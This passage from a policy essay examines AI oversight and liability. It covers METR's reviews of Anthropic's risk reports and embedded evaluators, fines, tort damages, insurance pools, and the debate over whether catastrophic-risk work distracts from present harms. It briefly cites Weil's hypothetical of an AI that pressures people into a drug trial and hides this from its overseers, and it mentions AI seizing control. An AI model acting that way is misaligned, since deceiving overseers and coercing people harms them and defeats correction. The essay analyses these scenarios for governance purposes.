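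The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

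Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a finding of low risk considerably less reassuring. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods give a result of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they also give that result 80% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" result should reduce the reader's estimate only to about 8.6%. If they give it only 10% of the time when the risk is high, the estimate should fall to about 1.2%.

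METR had reached a similar verdict on a different risk in May. Anthropic had argued in a February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

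The finding that the models were too limited to cause a catastrophe will stop being true if they keep improving. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

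### Who the auditors are and who controls them

METR's terms with Anthropic have improved. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR worked unpaid and Anthropic could edit the summary. For the October review, Anthropic had a veto. Then, on 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access much like an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) explains that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and more limited rights to publish.

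OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

In METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more candid than redacting without saying so, but readers still can't check METR's reasoning as they could recalculate an impact ratio from published counts. More access would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several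 plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot cancel its supervisor's legal powers. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

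METR's published criticisms are some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can criticise a release but can't stop it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, raised a different concern, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If only one team can run a test, nobody else can catch that team's mistakes.

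California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out covered audits after that. Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. A developer that followed all the required procedures could pass such an audit even if its tests were too weak to reveal a dangerous model.

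SB 813 provides for approved verifiers but may not create much demand for them. Shortly before Newsom signed the bill, Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* described it as voluntary. California's SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

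Illinois instead created demand for auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither state can fix the shortage of good tests by licensing auditors, because an independent auditor who uses a saturated test learns no more than the developer did.

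### What each side infers

People who want to regulate documented harms first can cite this as support, since a regulator can check whether a bias rule worked but may be almost as uncertain after reading a catastrophic-risk report as before. They can also argue that a reassuring report from a friendly auditor might protect a company from tougher questions. This is a good argument for implementing hiring audits now. But it doesn't show that catastrophic risk is any smaller, because METR's doubts are about how well anyone can detect that risk.

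Supporters of disclosure and audit can reply that outside scrutiny has already produced useful information. The UK testers found misconduct in a model they were testing for hacking skill. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it was preparing files for METR. Without METR's review, the public would have had only the company's "low" rating and no warning that the monitoring behind it was weaker than it looked. Supporters would want common tests, secure funding for evaluators, and access that a developer can't withdraw.

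Supporters of prior approval take the same review as evidence that developers should have to prove a model safe before releasing it. They argue that if a model is acceptable mainly because it is weak, a government should stop developers from building stronger models until there is another good reason to trust those models. But no number of clean tests can rule out a one-in-a-million failure in untested conditions, so supporters would have to say how much uncertainty they could tolerate.

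Sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor can rightly point out that METR agreed the risk was low, and that a weak test for danger is not evidence of danger, so METR's criticisms do not show that Anthropic's models are dangerous. But their preference for waiting for clear evidence depends on someone being able to recognise that evidence in time, and METR doubts that present methods make this possible.

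The evidence favours rules that treat passing and failing a test differently. Nine bad runs out of 43 justify stopping a release until the developer finds the cause, but the other safeguards should stay in place even if all 43 runs are clean. A finding that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe also needs an expiry date, because a newer model may be released before the finding is published. For example, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by the time METR published its review of the July models.

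## Whether penalties and liability can deter harms too large to pay for

Weak tests would matter less if developers had to pay for all the harm their models caused, because they would then have their own reason to look for dangers that auditors miss. Fines and damages both rely on this incentive. A retailer that sees a 10% chance of a $5 million discrimination settlement has an expected loss of $500,000. A hiring program that halves the chance cuts that loss by $250,000, so the retailer will pay $100,000 for one without an official having to tell it which to buy.

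### A firm can lose only what it owns

Suppose an AI developer is worth $100 billion and its work carries a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $10 trillion, or $10 billion a year. The developer's expected loss is at most 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year, because a court cannot collect more than the company has. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would save society $5 billion a year but save the developer at most $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it.

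The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $2 trillion to lose. A few technology companies have market values of roughly that size, but their share prices would collapse long before a court could turn that value into cash for victims.

The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in the magazine Noema that the developer also gains nothing by making the disaster smaller, since $5 trillion in harm would bankrupt it as surely as $10 trillion.

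A ruinous accident can make a company more reckless. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan warns that a company awaiting judgment might "gamble for resurrection". If it has $100 billion and expects to owe $150 billion, its owners will be left with nothing. A dangerous product launch with a one-in-five chance of earning another $100 billion then becomes attractive, because a second disaster would cost them nothing more.

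How soon a company reaches this point depends on its size. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Many start-ups could not, although the largest have grown much larger since he wrote. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that the race for market share and founders' overconfidence distort decisions more than the threat of bankruptcy does. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. If he is right, the calculation above is too optimistic, because it assumes that the developer weighs the risk rationally.

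### What the fines amount to

Officials can impose a fine before a disaster, while the company still has money. The largest fines in the table come from the EU's AI Act. Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024) gives the ceiling for prohibited practices, such as social scoring. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* gives the 3% ceiling for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Article 101*, which includes the 2026 amendments, keeps that figure. The American figures come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) and New York City's *§ 20-872 Penalties*.

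| Law | Maximum penalty | For a company with $20 billion in yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $600 million |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million |
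| New York City Local Law 144 | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones; each day of use counts separately | About $550,000 for a year of one continuing violation |

The $100 billion developer already has a $50 million incentive to buy the $1 billion precaution, so it needs another $950 million. If its turnover is $20 billion, even a certain fine of 3% every year would add only $600 million, leaving the incentive $350 million short. If the chance of a fine is one in ten, it adds only $60 million. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model could be a stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose its European sales.

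The two state laws on frontier models punish large developers only for failing to make required disclosures and for breaking their own safety frameworks. A developer that made those disclosures and followed a weak framework would owe nothing under either law, even if a disaster resulted. The threat of a $1 million fine may still make a company publish a document that costs less than that to write.

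Legislators had considered larger sums. They cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York lowered its penalties from $10 million and $30 million. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

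### Proving that an AI system caused the harm

Fines go to the state, so victims who want compensation have to sue. Under ordinary fault-based law, a claimant must prove that she suffered harm, that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm. The last two are difficult to prove when the system is opaque.

Causation would be hard to prove even with good experiments. In the invented laboratory test described earlier, 10% of volunteers succeeded without the model and 35% succeeded with an unprotected version. If real attackers resembled the volunteers, 10 of every 35 who succeeded with the unprotected model would have succeeded anyway. The model would have made the difference in the other 25 cases, or 71%, which should satisfy a court that requires causation to be more likely than not. With safeguards on, the success rate was 15%, so the model would have made the difference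 in only a third of successful attacks, and victims with no other evidence would lose. At the developer's own limit, a doubling of the success rate, the model would have made the difference in exactly half of successful attacks.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so claims based on fault still depend on each member state's national law.

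The EU has passed a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a judge can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only needs to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

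The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Discrimination alone is not enough for a claim, so the rejected job applicant and the woman refused a loan will have to use other laws. The directive also doesn't reach a model that its developer never puts on the market or into service. A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a generous defence for AI developers because they often can't explain their systems' behaviour.

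American judges could ease the burden of proof themselves. Ramakrishnan proposes letting juries find a developer negligent without further evidence if its model does something that would be a serious crime for a person, such as theft. This would help claimants who cannot find an expert witness, since many people who understand frontier models have worked for the developers or need their permission to study the models. Neither this change nor the European directive would help victims collect from a bankrupt company.

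### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risk while the companies can still pay. Courts would do this by awarding punitive damages, which are added to a victim's compensation to punish or deter.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, tricks or pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. The drug harms 100 participants, who each receive $100,000 in compensation, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so he would give each participant another $20 million.

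American courts would probably resist Weil's punitive award, which is 200 times the compensation. They generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Legislators could remove the malice or recklessness requirement but not the constitutional limit.

The jury would also have to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulators' estimates, but it doesn't make the number easier to estimate, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods show.

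Near misses must also be common enough. The $2 billion award makes the company bear the full expected cost only if every such use of the system ends in a successful lawsuit. If only one in five does, the award has to be $10 billion. The $100 billion developer's risk costs society $10 billion a year, so courts would need to make an award at least once every ten years on average. If awards were rarer, each would have to exceed everything the developer owns.

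Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that companies might also learn to prevent the small failures without reducing the larger danger. A developer could train its model never to deceive patients in a trial, and the model might still deceive people when more was at stake. Weil would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing that kind of small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

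Ramakrishnan worries more broadly that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from testing their models and keeping records, because claimants could use the results against them. New York employers who paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them may have reasoned the same way. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer causes harm that it had failed to look for or disclose.

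### Strict liability and negligence

Weil also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. He argues that this gives developers a reason to invent better precautions, and that courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a careful developer pays nothing. One of his reasons is that strict liability loses its deterrent effect when the harm would bankrupt the company.

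He gives the example of a company with $5 billion in assets that faces a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The company can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table show each programme's cost plus the remaining expected loss.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to the company under strict liability | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
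| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it would choose the safer advanced programme if it knew that a court would accept this as reasonable care, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but his figures don't support this, because that programme costs $200 million and the company expects to lose only $100 million if it does nothing.

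No compensation rule can make a self-interested company spend more on safety than it stands to lose. The $100 billion developer would not pay $1 billion a year to avoid an expected annual loss of $100 million, no matter how a court defined reasonable care.

### Executives' own money

Legislators could also make executives and directors personally liable. Ramakrishnan suggests doing so when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe and either did not hire credible outside investigators or skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Executives and directors could pay for very little of the damage, so the purpose is to influence their decisions beforehand.

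Suppose the developer's chief executive owns 1% of it and has $500 million in other assets. The $1 billion precaution costs her $10 million through her shares, but halving the 0.1% risk reduces the expected loss of her other assets by only $250,000, so she would still reject the precaution. Hiring outside investigators for $10 million would cost her $100,000 through her shares, and if it removed her personal liability, it would save her an expected $500,000. Personal liability can therefore encourage cheap measures that a court can easily check. Legislators would have to stop companies from insuring their executives against these claims, as they commonly do for other lawsuits.

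### Insurance and the nuclear pool

Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay for its risk before any accident and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer. Trout's model is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds.

Most existing insurance policies would not pay out after an AI catastrophe because they exclude harms such as nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout would require a few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophic risks, with no such exclusions. He would also bar each developer from using an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else, since that insurer would have little reason to challenge it.

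The market would not supply this insurance by itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of that amount, but that cover much above $500 million would not be available. He proposes that developers form a jointly owned insurance company, and that the government threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if the developers don't form one.

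Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that had neither an insurer nor enough capital to cover the risk itself could not release the model. For a risk of $10 trillion, this requirement would amount to a ban.

The United States addressed a similar problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, plant owners buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A small surcharge takes the pool above $16 billion. Liability is capped there, and Congress decides whether to provide further relief. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that under nuclear schemes of this kind, victims can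 claim from the operator without proving fault.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Their insurance pool eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last lawsuit did not end until 2003. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends limited liability without proof of fault for frontier AI developers, backed by compulsory insurance. This liability would also cover events that could easily have become catastrophes.

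Such a pool would suit a disaster costing $15 billion. If ten developers shared the bill equally, each would owe $1.5 billion, which the largest could pay, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But the limit weakens deterrence for much larger disasters. A developer that caused $10 trillion in harm would still owe only $1.5 billion, so its expected loss would fall from $100 million a year to $1.5 million. Weil rejects the nuclear model for this reason. He points out that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

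### When nobody is left to collect

Compensation, insurance and executives' personal assets would all be useless after human extinction. The threat of a lawsuit also won't deter an executive who isn't already deterred by the prospect of her own death.

Weil's damages for near misses could still apply, because courts would collect them before a catastrophe happened. American agencies value a life at roughly $13 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of about $100 quadrillion, without counting future generations. If a jury decided that a near miss had carried a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the award would be about $100 billion, enough to bankrupt the developer. At one in a billion, it would be about $100 million, which the developer could easily pay. Juries have no existing test to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

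Trout has also proposed that the government charge developers premiums for disasters that no private company will insure. For extinction, the premium would effectively be a tax on risk, since the government could never pay a claim. The developer in the first example would owe $10 billion a year, and the $1 billion precaution would cut its bill by $5 billion, so it would buy the precaution. But officials would have to know that the risk was 0.1% and that the precaution halved it. Weil doubts that they could set such a tax, because the effect of a developer's decisions on AI risk is much harder to measure than the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide on the climate.

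Ramakrishnan concludes that independent inspectors need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Weil objects that regulators would face the same uncertainty as a jury and would have to decide earlier, with less evidence. That is true, but a licensing office can refuse permission without putting a figure on the harm, which a tax or damages award requires.

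## Whether the two concerns compete

Licensing offices, audits and insurance schemes all need money, specialists and legislators' time. People who want regulators to start with documented harms often fear that work on extinction risk will leave less of these for problems such as biased hiring. Some people who worry about extinction fear instead that legislators will pass a law on deepfakes or hiring software and think they have dealt with AI. Both fears are claims about cause and effect, so we can check them against what the public, researchers and legislators have done.

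### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Critics have mostly made the first claim in the press. A *Nature* editorial in 2023, for example, argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI and lets a small group of executives dominate the debate on regulation. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turned such statements into an argument with explicit premises. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

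1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

A further premise holds that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of existential risk does. Executives are prominent in the debate, as they were in debates about tobacco and energy, where they played risks down. Companies still react to present harms, as Google did in 2024 when it withdrew an image generator that had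 produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but accept that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about bias might spend money on cleaning its training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

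Most of this evidence consists of single examples. Google's withdrawal shows that a company will respond to public embarrassment, not that regulators give bias enough attention. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. Still, the burden of proof is on those who allege a distraction, and they haven't offered better evidence.

The reverse claim is no better supported. When Governor Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he argued partly that it ignored smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. He used one set of risks as a reason not to legislate on another. But he also cited the burden on companies, and a year later he signed SB 53.

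### What survey experiments found

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, published in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout.

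The experiments are good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between AI's dangers. However, participants could worry about both discrimination and extinction, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with one grant to award, has to choose. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show how years of news coverage affect officials' priorities. To test that, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and bills over time.

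### Two research fields that rarely meet

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped which authors had written papers together. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the groups, so these links depend on a few people.

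Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were within their own field. The overall figure of 83.1% is higher than both, apparently because it counts each collaboration between the fields once, while the separate percentages each include it. For example, if safety researchers had 1,000 collaborations among themselves, there would be about 361 between the fields and 773 among ethics researchers. Then 1,773 of the 2,134 collaborations, or 83.1%, would be within either field.

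The three figures are therefore consistent if the calculation covers only authors who worked exclusively on one subject. These specialists do collaborate within their own subject more than chance would predict, since random pairing would put only about half of their collaborations there. But they are a minority of the authors with at least two papers, since 2,328 of those 4,564 authors, or 51%, had used keywords from both subjects.

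*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined the content of 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, including preprints from research labs. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously the paper engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study classed papers that scored 1 or 2 on both scales as "disengaged", and 95.4% of the papers did.

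Many of these papers mentioned the other field in passing. The share that never mentioned it was 75% for ethics and 60% for safety. The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked a sample, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, but this is a weaker check than independent agreement.

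Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field's approach, and ethics papers were about four times as likely to do so as safety papers. In another 59, researchers tried to connect the two fields' problems, often by asking whose values a model should learn. The public quarrel is therefore a poor guide to most researchers' work.

Neither study shows that the fields compete. An engineer who studies how to keep a model from helping someone create a virus has no particular reason to cite work on mortgage lending, and ignoring that work doesn't take money from it. Separation does have drawbacks, because each field may reinvent methods that the other already has. But showing competition would require finding ethics projects that lost funding to safety projects.

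### How experts rank the dangers

If governments have to choose, they will want to know which dangers are worse. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts on that question, conducted in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if organisations carried on as before and then if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

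| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practice | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, whether through misuse, misalignment or accident | 21.5% | 12% |
| Deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | About 17% | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination | Above 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

The rows in this table don't describe the same kind of event, which weakens the support it seems to give people who worry about catastrophe. For physical harm, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, and for financial loss more than $100 billion. For discrimination, it meant systemic oppression on a global scale. The severity scale from MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, places widespread or institutionalised discrimination at level 3 of 5, the same level as accidents that kill between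 one and 99 people. Anyone who thinks institutionalised discrimination is worse than such an accident will object to the scale before reaching the results.

Different experts also rated different risks, because they gave estimates only in areas they knew. In discrimination, 100 claimed expertise, and in weapons and cyberattacks, 84 did. Specialists may overrate the danger they study. Saeri and colleagues note that participants in forecasting tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030, though for much larger disasters.

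The ranking doesn't divide neatly between the two camps. Five risks stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons. The other three were concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental damage, all of which AI ethics researchers have studied for years. Pragmatic efforts reduced the expected severity of all 24 risks, but the study didn't estimate what reducing each risk would cost, so a government can't use it to decide where extra money would do the most good.

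### The compromise in the EU's Code of Practice

Trade-offs are easier to see in lawmaking, because drafters must decide what to include. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the negotiations on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Some participants wanted "systemic risk" to mean mainly extreme dangers, while others wanted equal concern for fundamental rights. Including rights would have covered harms more likely to happen soon and to affect many vulnerable people, but it would have made developers' costs harder to predict.

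The drafters compromised. The Code recognises risks to fundamental rights as one of five types of systemic risk, but its list of four specified risks covers them only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation.

Developers must still consider rights when they search for further risks, but discrimination may not meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly read this as requiring the newest models to make the risk significantly worse. Suppose hundreds of employers use a new model that marks down job applicants with African names. If older models mark down the same applicants just as often, the developer can conclude that the problem isn't systemic, however many people it affects. Hacker and colleagues regard this requirement as a conceptual error in the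 Act, since a widely used older model can do as much damage as a new one.

The critics have a point here, because the drafters had limited room for mandatory tests and used nearly all of it for catastrophic risks. But they removed no existing protection, and the Act covers biased hiring in its separate rules on high-risk systems. The European Union postponed those rules for other reasons.

### Federal oversight in exchange for state laws

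In the United States, members of Congress have repeatedly tried to displace state AI laws, and the protections at stake have changed each time. The broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, explains that it would have displaced every state law written specifically for AI and replaced them with "essentially nothing". It would have displaced Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination and probably New York City's hiring law. It would also have blocked the frontier laws that California and New York were then preparing, so both concerns were at stake. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

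House Republican leaders considered another attempt that November, this time through the annual defence bill (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress left the measure out of the bill, and Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws in December.

The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, offered a real exchange. It would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists the laws that the sponsors expected it to displace:

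- a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data;
- part of another Californian law, on watermarks in AI-generated content;
- the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the sponsors said they would "federalize".

In return, the federal draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the state laws cap the total at between $1 million and $3 million.

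New York City's bias audits and most of Colorado's new act would have survived because they regulate use, though a developer might still have argued that Colorado's duty to describe training data to customers was a rule about development. The draft would more clearly have overridden the two Californian laws. Summaries of training data can help researchers trace the source of a model's bias, and watermarks can help people recognise fakes. The draft would therefore have removed some protections against present harm as part of a deal on catastrophic risk.

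But the groups most concerned about catastrophe had not asked for this deal. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it, partly because states had done more than the draft to protect children and consumers. The push to displace state laws came from people who wanted fewer of them, including Jay Obernolte, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, who had supported the 2025 moratorium. The sponsors narrowed the effect on state laws when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

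Events since 2025 give the best support for the distraction argument, which holds that attention to catastrophic risk crowds out attention to bias. Colorado dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the EU postponed its rules on hiring software. In the same period, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on frontier AI, and the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose models.

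Yet opposition to regulation and weak enforcement explain more of the losses than competition between the two concerns does. Trump and the businesses that fought Colorado's act objected to the rules themselves and were not trying to free up resources for preventing extinction. Similar pressure weakened the frontier AI laws of New York and California. New York City's consumer department neglected the city's hiring law even though it had no frontier models to supervise.

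### How smaller harms might add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2026 study of research papers, argues that the two concerns partly overlap. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, overt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, in roughly these steps:

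1. AI systems cause separate problems, including manipulation, security breaches, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of people's rights.
2. The problems make one another worse. Criminals use stolen personal data to produce more convincing fakes, for example, and people who have seen many fakes stop believing genuine warnings.
3. Institutions become less able to absorb shocks, but no single problem seems serious enough to justify drastic action.
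4. A shock arrives that a healthier society would have survived, such as a cyberattack on power grids.
5. Failures spread from one system to another until society can no longer recover.

Suppose a severe blackout happens once every 20 years, and a healthy society has a one in 1,000 chance of never recovering from it. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then one in 20,000. If years of fraud and lost trust raise the chance of not recovering to one in 100, the yearly risk rises tenfold to one in 2,000, even though blackouts are no more common.

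Hacker and colleagues, including Kasirzadeh, describe one way discrimination could contribute to catastrophic harm. A bias in one widely used language model can spread to products for hiring, lending and content moderation, much as one faulty credit score can affect every bank that uses it. People who are turned away everywhere may lose faith in the whole system, and if enough do, the institutions become unstable.

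Another account of gradual risk doesn't depend on a sudden shock. In a 2025 paper summarised by Saeri and colleagues, Jan Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments and companies currently need people's labour and consent. Workers can check their power by striking, customers by shopping elsewhere and citizens by voting. These checks may stop working if AI replaces people in enough of these roles.

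### Objections to the accumulative view

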